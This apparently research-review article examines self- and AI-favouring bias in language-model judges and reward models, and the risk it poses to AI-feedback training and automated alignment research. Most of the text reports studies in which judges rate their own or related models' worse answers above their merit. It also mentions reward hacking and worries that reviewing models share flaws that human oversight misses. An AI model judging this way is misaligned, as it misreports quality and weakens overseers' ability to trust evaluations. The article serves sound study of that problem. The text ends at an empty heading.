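# Self- and AI-favoring judgment as a hazard for AI-feedback training and automated alignment research

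## How models came to grade, reward and review other models

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers build one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to continue text from the web, books and computer code. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, which requires judging which of its answers are good. People did most of this judging at first, but language models now do much of it. They score other models' answers, pick the better of two, and supply the rewards used to train new models. Developers also use them to look for misbehavior in a model before its release and to help with research on making AI systems safe.

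Experiments suggest that language models sometimes favor their own writing, the writing of related models, or AI writing in general over work that is as good or better. A model trained on such a grader's scores may learn its biases along with its sound judgments, and a model that reviews another may miss flaws they share. Researchers still dispute how large the effect is and how much harm it does.

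### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model instructed in ordinary language to score an output or choose the better of two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, includes a scoring prompt that instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of an answer to a user's question, consider its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and finish with a number from 1 to 10.

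Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their judges give whole-number scores from 0 to 9 and then got more out of them than a single digit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could average the ten scores, each weighted by its probability $p(x)$:

$$s = \sum_x x\,p(x)$$

A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields 7.4, which separates answers that would otherwise tie.

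In pairwise choice, the judge sees a question and two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) let the judge choose the first answer, choose the second, or call a tie. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, the judge saw every question twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the two verdicts agreed, that verdict stood. If only one was a tie, the other stood. If they favored different answers, the result was a tie.

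Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them. Training methods often sample several answers to the same question, and eight answers need eight scores but 28 verdicts if each is compared with every other. Liu and colleagues mainly used scoring for this reason. Some judges also write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which is slower still. In the same experiments, these reasoning judges took up as many machines as the training they supervised.

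A reward model does a judge's job in a more specialized form. It is usually a language model that a developer has retrained to output a single numerical score for an answer's quality instead of text. Judges and reward models now overlap, since a "generative reward model" is a judge that writes its assessment in words and whose verdict is used as a reward.

### From human labels to model labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), starts with imitation: the model learns to copy answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The usual formula makes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

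$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Finally, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out after seeing no benefit from it.

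Many recent systems use a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The policy writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm reinforces or discourages each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. A judge that gives every answer an extra point therefore has no effect on training, but one that gives the extra point only to answers in a familiar style changes what the policy learns.

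Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a developer can skip the reward model altogether and train on the pairs themselves. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won a comparison, $y_l$ for the one that lost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of it from before training. The method minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

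Training with this formula raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with both measured against the starting copy, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to that copy. The formula is the same whether a person or a model picked the winner. Human labelers are slow and must be paid, so developers had good reason to try using a model instead.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. They first wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered provocative requests, criticized its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. Then a model read pairs of answers and chose the one that fit a principle better. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices, along with human comparisons for helpfulness,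 and used it for reinforcement learning as they would have with human labels. AI-feedback training is any training in which some or all of the reward or preference labels come from a model instead of people.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several answers to each prompt and score them itself. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produced the next version of the model, which wrote and judged the next batch. The judge therefore changed along with the policy, whereas earlier reward models had usually stayed fixed while the policy trained.

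### Where models supply rewards now

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the work, either by comparing a math answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Essays and research reports can't be checked this way, and according to Liu and colleagues, learning from human or AI feedback remains the predominant method for such tasks.

Developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, for a good answer to a particular question. A model may also write the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model a question and a reference answer and asks for four classes of criteria: essential points whose omission invalidates the response, important points, optional ones such as extra depth or style, and pitfalls. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research assistant, the judge considers one criterion at a time, ignores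 every other quality of the answer, and gives a score between 0 and 2, which the researchers halve to get the reward. A judge's own idea of quality can differ considerably from the written criteria. In one case from *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three judges all credited a report for its fresh citations and concrete benchmark figures, although the rubric's most heavily weighted criterion was about an explanation that the report lacked entirely.

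The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes how a model can reward itself. The model writes responses to an open-ended prompt, then acts as critic and ranks them by pairwise comparison. The critic uses core rubrics that express the company's values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking (earning high marks by exploiting flaws in the grading), and rubrics that staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Unless a rubric is mandatory, the critic may weigh it against its "internal priors". Moonshot first trained the critic on existing preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that better judgment on those tasks carries over to questions of taste.

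Moonshot widened the practice with its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models for chat, coding, search, and creating documents and other artifacts. These supplement automatic checks, and Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to any one of them. Kimi K2 also helped train K2.5. It wrote some of the candidate answers K2.5 learned from and gave feedback on visual puzzles.

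DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has dropped conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer and evaluate at the same time. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with only a small, varied set of human annotations. The company uses these rewards to train specialist models for separate domains, and more than ten specialists then act as teachers for the single model it releases.

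Anthropic has used Constitutional AI since 2023, and has replaced the original list of principles with a long document that explains the values it wants its model, Claude, to have. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train future versions of Claude on these conversations and rankings. Human workers from outside platforms still help by choosing preferred responses and evaluating safety, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

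Models also did much of the checking for that release. Tools built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. In a separate audit, an investigator model put Opus 5 through about 3,200 simulated scenario sessions, and a judge model scored its behavior on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic then had another Claude model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the findings with the company's internal discussions, and revised the draft after Mythos 5 flagged omissions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, describes using reasoning models to examine users' responses and find misbehavior that nobody had thought to test for.

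Some researchers also want models to do alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. Current alignment methods depend on people being able to supervise the system. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since collapsed, set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Each generation of models would help align the next, so that human researchers would not have to solve the problem for superhuman systems directly. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers it a "much easier" task to build a model that matches people at alignment research and deserves their trust. In automated alignment research, AI agents would do a large share of the proposing, experimenting and evaluating, so models would be judging work meant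 to keep models safe.

### The argument for a hazard

These practices let a judge's partiality influence later models in several ways. The argument that this partiality makes AI-feedback training and automated alignment research unsafe has five premises.

1. Judges favor their own work, the work of related models, or AI-written work in general beyond its merit. A judge that picks its own answer because the answer is right does not count. The premise concerns marks that a fair and competent reader would not have given.

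2. Training on the judges' verdicts passes the favor on. The policy becomes more likely to write whatever scored well, and that includes any turn of phrase, opinion or habit that scored well only because the judge was partial to it.

3. Repeated rounds compound the favor, or at any rate fail to correct it. Transformer compares the process to the telephone game: an instruction to check work carefully could turn, after a few retellings, into an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. If later rounds washed the favor out instead, a developer could tolerate a good deal of it at the start.

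4. Models that review successors and safety research share the favor, so review does not catch it. A second reader is useful against an error only if that reader is not prone to the same one, and the reviewing models often come from the same line as the model under review, as they did for Claude Opus 5. In research, a model might approve a flawed training method for the same reasons that led its sibling to propose it.

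5. The problem worsens as models grow more capable and people check less. Chen and colleagues worry that stronger judges, confident in their own answers even when these are wrong, could dismiss better answers from other models. Meanwhile the work grows in volume and difficulty, so that people inspect a smaller share of it and have more trouble telling whether a verdict was right.

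## Telling deserved from undeserved self-preference

The argument's first premise is that judges favor work beyond its merit. Counting how often a judge votes for itself cannot establish this, because the judge may have written the better answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so in only 18.8%. But the other judges also ranked Opus 5's answers first overall, so most of its votes for itself agreed with theirs. They ranked Qwen's answers last, and Qwen, despite rarely voting for itself, still placed its answers a little higher than the other judges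 did.

Measuring undeserved favor therefore requires a second opinion about which answer is better. Where no program can check the work, that opinion has to come from people or other models, and the choice of judge affects the result.

### Splitting the self-vote

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's bias as its self-preference score minus its task accuracy. The judge compares its own answer to each question with one from another model, the reference. Its self-preference score is the probability that it votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders of presentation and then over all the questions. Its task accuracy is the share of questions on which its answer is better than the reference, as determined by an oracle, meaning whatever settles which answer is really better. Bias therefore measures how much more often the judge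 votes for its own answer than that answer is actually better.

Now split the questions by the oracle's verdict. Let $D$ (deserved preference) be the judge's average vote for itself where its answer is better, $U$ (undeserved preference) its average vote for itself where its answer is worse, and $a$ its accuracy. The self-preference score is then $aD + (1-a)U$, and subtracting $a$ gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1-a)\,U - a\,(1-D)$$

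The term with $U$ is unearned credit. The term with $D$ is merit that the judge failed to recognize in its own work.

Suppose a judge with an accuracy of 0.7, a deserved preference of 0.9 and an undeserved preference of 0.4 gets 100 questions. Its answer is better on 70 of them, and it votes for itself on 63 of those. Its answer is worse on the other 30, and it votes for itself on 12 of those. It votes for itself 75 times in total, although its answer is better only 70 times, so its self-preference score is 0.75 and its bias is 0.05.

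The five surplus votes are the judge's 12 errors in its own favor minus its 7 errors against itself. With only 7 errors in its own favor, the bias would have been zero, but the judge would still have picked its own worse answer 7 times out of 30. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on $U$, as *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* had done for tasks with checkable answers.

### A control for hard questions

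Guessing can look like undeserved self-preference. The questions on which a judge's answer is worse are often ones it finds hard, and a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answers half the time, even if it has no preference for them. Against a reference model that beats it on 90% of questions, its self-preference score is 0.5, its accuracy is 0.1 and its bias is 0.4, which looks like a strong preference for its own answers. Against a model that it beats on 90% of questions, the same guessing produces a bias of −0.4.

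Roytburg and colleagues control for this with what they call the evaluator quality baseline. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to the reference, they look for a third model's answer that also lost to that reference. They then have the judge compare this proxy answer with the reference. If several models failed on the question, they average the results over all of them. This takes the judge's own answer out of the comparison but keeps the question equally hard. They count as evidence of self-preference only the amount by which the judge votes for its own losing answers more often than for other models' losing answers.

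In the example, the judge voted for its own worse answers 40% of the time. If it also votes for another model's equally wrong answers 35% of the time, only 5 of those 40 percentage points reflect self-preference. Over the 100 questions, self-preference then explains 1.5 of the 12 unearned votes, and the judge would have cast the other 10.5 for a wrong answer even if another model had written it.

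### What survived the correction

The researchers reran four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 queries. Math, programming and multiple-choice questions came from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves*. Data on following instructions, translation and truthfulness came from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). News summaries came from Panickssery and colleagues' study of whether judges recognize their own writing, and reading-comprehension questions came from Mahbub and Feng's attempt to disguise authorship. Most of the judges were open models from 2024, which are much less capable than current models. The table averages the published results for individual judges.

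| Task (dataset) | Judges | Votes for own worse answer | Surplus over other models' worse answers | Judges with a significant surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH-500) | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 points | 2 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 points | 7 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 points | 7 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38.4% | +6.6 points | 5 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 3 | 32.2% | +4.8 points | 3 |
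| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35.0% | +11.0 points | 3 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 2 | 48.0% | −20.0 points | 0 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 2 | 48.6% | −21.3 points | 0 |

The study's best-known figure, 89.6%, is the average percentage by which the undeserved vote shrank once the researchers subtracted the vote for proxies. Roytburg and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a possible reduction in measurement error, and in their introduction as the share of measured self-preference that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. They calculated the reduction separately for each judge and dataset. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, voted for its own wrong math answers 54.1% of the time, and 20.0 points remained after the subtraction, a reduction of 63%. The plain average of these reductions, over the 50 combinations of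 judge and dataset outside news summaries, matches the 89.6% to within rounding. With the summaries it would be 93.5%.

So the figure covers only undeserved votes, and it is an average of percentages. Some of those percentages exceed 100 because some judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on multiple-choice questions was 167%. Capping these cases at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The undeserved vote averaged 38.8% across these 50 combinations, and 4.8 percentage points of that, or about an eighth, exceeded the control.

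An eighth is much less than earlier work had implied, but 28 of the 54 combinations still had a statistically significant surplus, where chance alone would produce about three. Another 21 had a surplus of zero or less. Some of the surpluses that remained were large. Llama-3.3-70B's was 23 points on multiple choice and Gemma 2 9B's was 23 points on following instructions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, bigger models tended to have larger surpluses. Losing statistical significance also doesn't always mean there is no effect. Qwen2.5-7B's surplus of 9.4 points on math just missed the usual threshold, but the test used only 29 questions.

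The correction also changes which judges look worst. On AlpacaEval, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had the highest undeserved vote, at 49.8%, but that is close to a coin flip, and its surplus was −0.2 points. The 32B version had the lowest undeserved vote, at 22.3%, but more than half of that was surplus. A developer who picked a judge by the uncorrected numbers would have avoided the smallest model and chosen the 32B version, which had the larger surplus.

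Letting the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably help. In a smaller test of five models on math, programming and multiple choice, 7 of the 15 model-task combinations still had a significant surplus. Llama-3.3-70B's surplus on multiple choice dropped from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B, which had no surplus on math without reasoning, had an 18-point surplus with it.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured how evenly the judges' votes were split, using entropy, which is highest for an even split. On questions that a judge had answered badly, the entropy of its votes was similar whether it was judging its own answer or a proxy's (correlation 0.85). This is consistent with ordinary difficulty being the main source of the errors, although the evidence is indirect.

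The control depends on how closely the judge's answer and the proxy's match in quality. Both lost to the same reference, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong, but it may well matter for news summaries. GPT-4 voted for its own losing CNN summaries 49% of the time and for other models' losing summaries about 67% of the time. The proxies included DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, both newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which seems likelier than GPT-4 having a bias against its own work. Overall, judges that often beat the reference had proxies that also often beat it, with a correlation of 0.85, so the matching was not grossly inaccurate. Excluding proxies built by the judge's own developer made little difference.

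### Gold judges, and who judges them

For open-ended tasks, the usual oracle is a panel of outside models. Chen, Wang and colleagues call the panel's verdicts gold judgments and build their measure, the DBG score, on the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. They assume that a judge's mark for an answer is the answer's true quality plus whatever bias the judge has toward it. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and its rival's, $b$ is the judge's bias toward its own, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that converts reward gaps into win probabilities, then

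$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. A positive score means that the judge rates its own answers above their worth.

The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers tested only judges from other model families. One result shows why a reference point is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen looked slightly biased toward itself. But the panel's gold judgments favored Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which means Qwen was underrating itself if the panel was right.

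Because the formula's curve flattens as the quality gap grows, a bias of 0.5 raises the vote by 12 points when the two answers are equally good, but by less than 2 points when the gap is 3. Two judges with the same bias can therefore get very different DBG scores if one judge's answers are closer in quality to those they are compared with.

The DBG score is also calculated by the same subtraction as Roytburg and colleagues' bias, with the panel as the oracle, so guessing can inflate it too. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct got a DBG score of 41.7 points when it judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but Roytburg and colleagues put its surplus at −0.2 using the same responses and gold labels. The model was very poor at telling the answers apart, and its opponent was far better.

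A deeper weakness is that the gold judges are language models too. The method works if their biases are small or cancel out, so Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the panel of gold judges with human annotators on 100 instructions. The humans preferred the larger of two Llama models 63% of the time, and the panel did so 66% of the time. But they agreed on only 74% of individual items, and would have agreed on about 54% by chance, given how often each chose the larger model. That gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The larger models' DBG scores are often just 2 or 3 points, no bigger than the 3-point gap between the panel's win rate and the human one.

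Roytburg and colleagues measured agreement among the same three gold judges and found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68. They take this as reassurance, but it could equally be a warning, since the models seem to agree with each other more than they agree with people, though the two checks used different samples. Three votes are less informative if the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing judges from different families did not by itself make their errors independent. Within juries drawn from one family, the errors had correlations of 0.66 or higher. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging three votes reduces random error only about as much as 1.25 independent votes would. A mixed panel presumably does better than that, but not as well as three independent judges.

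Ansari and colleagues use a panel differently, comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from the seven other judges. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The bias was largest in GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 positions. The published averages imply that Sol typically ranked its own answer between first and second, while the other judges ranked it between fourth and fifth.

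This design avoids treating a good model's deserved preference for its own answers as bias, but it limits how much bias a highly ranked model can show. The other judges already ranked Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias of 0.97 is nearly the most it could have had. On rubric scores, which have more room for small differences, Opus 5 gave its own answers almost exactly what the others gave them. Without a finished physician review, nobody can yet determine whether Sol overrates its answers or the other judges miss something good in them. The study is the best evidence that strong current models rate their own work more favorably than other models do, but that isn't quite evidence that their ratings are wrong.

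Using a program or human raters to assess quality avoids the circularity of relying on another model, and the few studies that do this find less self-preference. According to the summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Guey and Bougault used a deterministic checker to decide which answers were valid and found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, although they could not exclude effects below 13 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores as the reference for answers from three models. It then subtracted what judges from other families had in common, and the remainder for each family was within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. Results vary between judges even when the paired answers are of equal quality. Of the 20 judges that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, eight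 favored themselves and nine disfavored themselves, according to the summary in *A Shared Taste*.

### A judge with a taste

Suppose a judge model writes short answers that open with a caveat, and it gives the same extra credit to any answer in that style, whether it, a person or a rival model wrote the answer. Is it favoring itself?

In one sense the judge plainly does show undeserved self-preference, since it will vote for its own answers in some cases where they are worse. Whether the evaluator quality baseline detects this depends on the proxies. If they write long, confident answers, the judge will prefer its own wrong answers to theirs, which will produce a surplus. If they write short answers with caveats, as the judge does, the surplus will vanish even though the judge hasn't changed. The DBG score depends in the same way on the gold judges. It will reveal the judge's preference for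 this style if they don't share it and miss it if they do, whatever human readers think.

Some of the self-preference that researchers have measured does look like a taste for style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in a single style, chosen to be "attractive", and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 18.7 points to 7.2. The rewriting left the meaning mostly intact, so a bias toward the judge's own content should not have shrunk this much, but more than a third of the effect remained.

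In one check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only those proxies that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that the two responses differed in their reasoning and wording but not in their conclusion. Three of 11 judges still preferred their own response: Llama-3.3-70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. (These figures are rough, because the comparison with unrestricted proxies in the same check does not match the main results.) The shared conclusion cannot explain their preference. These judges may have preferred their own way of arguing, or they may have recognized their own work.

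A preference for familiar text does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge and still found some self-preference on programming tasks, though hardly any on health questions.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied models' taste without having them write any prose. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, covering events, characters, settings and style, and had each model choose 20, repeating this 30 times. The models' preferences were distinct enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.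 If the same taste guided both choosing and judging, each model should have scored its own selections highest.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, more than a point, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. When they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the remaining effect was 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, it was 0.18 points, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis let the effect vary from judge to judge. In this test, a model's taste in writing did not lead it to favor its own selections. As is usual in such tests, the other models' ratings defined quality, so the test could not detect a taste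 shared by all ten.

A preference for model-written text that all models share may be a larger effect than each model's preference for its own text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models strongly preferred model-written text in general and had no detectable extra preference for their own. Comparing models with one another will never reveal a preference they all share, because their judgments won't differ.

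Chae and colleagues' second experiment separates favor for the self from a judge's taste. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and described each one, truthfully or not, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The label alone moved the average score by 0.43 points, and the actual author made no difference. This is favor for the self in the strictest sense, since the content was identical and only the supposed authorship changed.

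The first premise does not require anything so strict. The judge with a taste for caveats gives undeserved marks whenever fair readers don't share its taste. The distinction matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem, because hiding the author's name removes the effect of a label but not the effect of a taste. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, the judges favored their own answers about as much with the names hidden as with the names shown.

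## Why a judge favors its own writing

The judges in Ansari and colleagues' medical experiment favored their own answers even when they saw no names, so something in the text must have influenced them. Researchers have proposed three causes of self-preference, and more than one may affect the same judge. On the recognition account, a judge favors an answer because it recognizes the answer as its own. On the familiarity account, a judge favors text it finds predictable, and its own writing is unusually predictable to it. On the identity account, a judge favors whatever a label or instruction connects with itself, however the text reads.

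| Cause | If someone hides the names | If someone else paraphrases the judge's answer | If another model imitates the judge's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Favor remains if the style reveals the author | Favor shrinks as the answer gets harder to recognize | The imitation gains favor if the judge mistakes it for its own work |
| Familiarity | Favor remains | Favor shrinks as the answer gets less predictable | The imitation gains favor even if the judge knows who wrote it |
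| Identity | Favor disappears, unless the judge guesses the author | Favor remains as long as the label does | The imitation gains nothing without a label |

Hiding names therefore tests the identity account. Paraphrasing is less informative because it makes an answer both harder to recognize and less predictable. Imitation can separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity if researchers also ask the judge who wrote the text.

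### Recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favor their own writing because they recognize it, using news summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and people. The researchers showed a model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which was better. They averaged the model's confidence over both orders of presentation, so a score of 0.5 meant no recognition or no preference. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones.

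The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer the authorship question. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. The examples didn't indicate which summary was better, yet the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Training on one set of articles had the same effect on the other set.

To check whether any training on pairs of summaries would have the same effect, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. All of these copies fell on the same line, with self-preference changing only about as much as self-recognition. Improved writing doesn't seem to explain the trained models' preference for their own summaries either, because judges slightly preferred the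 summaries written before training.

These controls leave some gaps. A model that always answers "1" or answers at random scores 0.5 on both questions, so those two controls would fall on the line whether or not recognition causes preference. Training also made the models more confident, which could explain the result. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its answer in 58% of cases when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. If the models already leaned slightly toward their own summaries on both questions, more confidence would have raised both scores even if recognition did not cause preference. The experiment also did not check whether the preferred summaries were really worse. On the same two datasets, no surplus of undeserved votes remained after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for hard questions. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal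 link, but not full validation of it.

The link could also run the other way, with a judge claiming whichever text it likes best as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to identify their own answer chose the one they thought best, regardless of who wrote it. Recognition and preference would then be correlated because both tests would measure which answer the model likes best.

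In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found a similar confusion in ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of the ten possible authors, the models chose correctly between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as chance. At least 94% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good prose with the same two families. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, they averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

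A judge that compares two answers may still recognize its own, because that task is easier. Panickssery and colleagues also found much weaker recognition when models saw one summary at a time. A model may also have information about authorship that doesn't show up in its answers. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern in a small Llama 3 model's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny that it wrote a text.

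*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a more recent test. It measures self-preference by dividing how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed work by how often it wrongly passes the failed work of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then calculated the ratio separately for work the models claimed and work they denied writing. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for claimed work and 0.72 for denied work. The gap was smaller on health questions (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on following instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

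The programming result looks like strong support for recognition, except for the 0.72 ratio. If recognition only added favor, judges should treat their own unrecognized code like anyone else's, and the ratio would be near 1. Instead, they were harsher on it. They may have claimed code that looked right to them and disowned code that looked wrong. If so, their opinion of the code again affected whether they recognized it.

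### Familiarity

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $N$ words to a question $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each word after reading everything before it. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) If the model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A model writes by choosing words that it considers likely, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity for it.

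*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) first measured self-preference by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human votes 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. Some of that gap may have arisen because the pairs GPT-4 lost were harder to judge. People preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs, and many of its losses may have been narrow.

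The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Four of the six models they tested this way favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose an answer about as often whether they or another model had written it. If that holds generally, self-preference is a side effect of a preference for low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it.

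Perplexity values were not available for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. The six models were small and dated from 2023. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models, which also favored low-perplexity text more than people did. But the dataset contained none of these models' own answers, so the comparison could not show whether familiarity explained their self-preference.

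One of the GPT-4 examples suggests how such a preference might work. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred the answer with the disclaimer. GPT-4 could have done so without recognizing its own work, because a judge that expects a disclaimer would find any answer that includes one more familiar.

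Familiarity probably does not fully explain the bias, since the programming ratio in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation* was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs. The test is only partial, because few of the less predictable outputs were the judges' own and outputs within the most predictable quarter still vary somewhat in predictability.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity was not a substantial cause in their blind test. The judges did not reliably favor their own story ingredients, which should have been the most familiar to them. But the ingredients were prewritten, which removed the differences in wording that perplexity mostly measures, so the test is weak evidence about a judge reading essays.

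Length might also produce apparent self-preference if judges like long answers and some models write them. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.31 places on average, but the models showed less self-preference on their unusually long answers. In the programming results, self-preference was higher for longer programs, with a ratio of 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest, but this may be only because longer programs are harder to check.

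### Belief about identity

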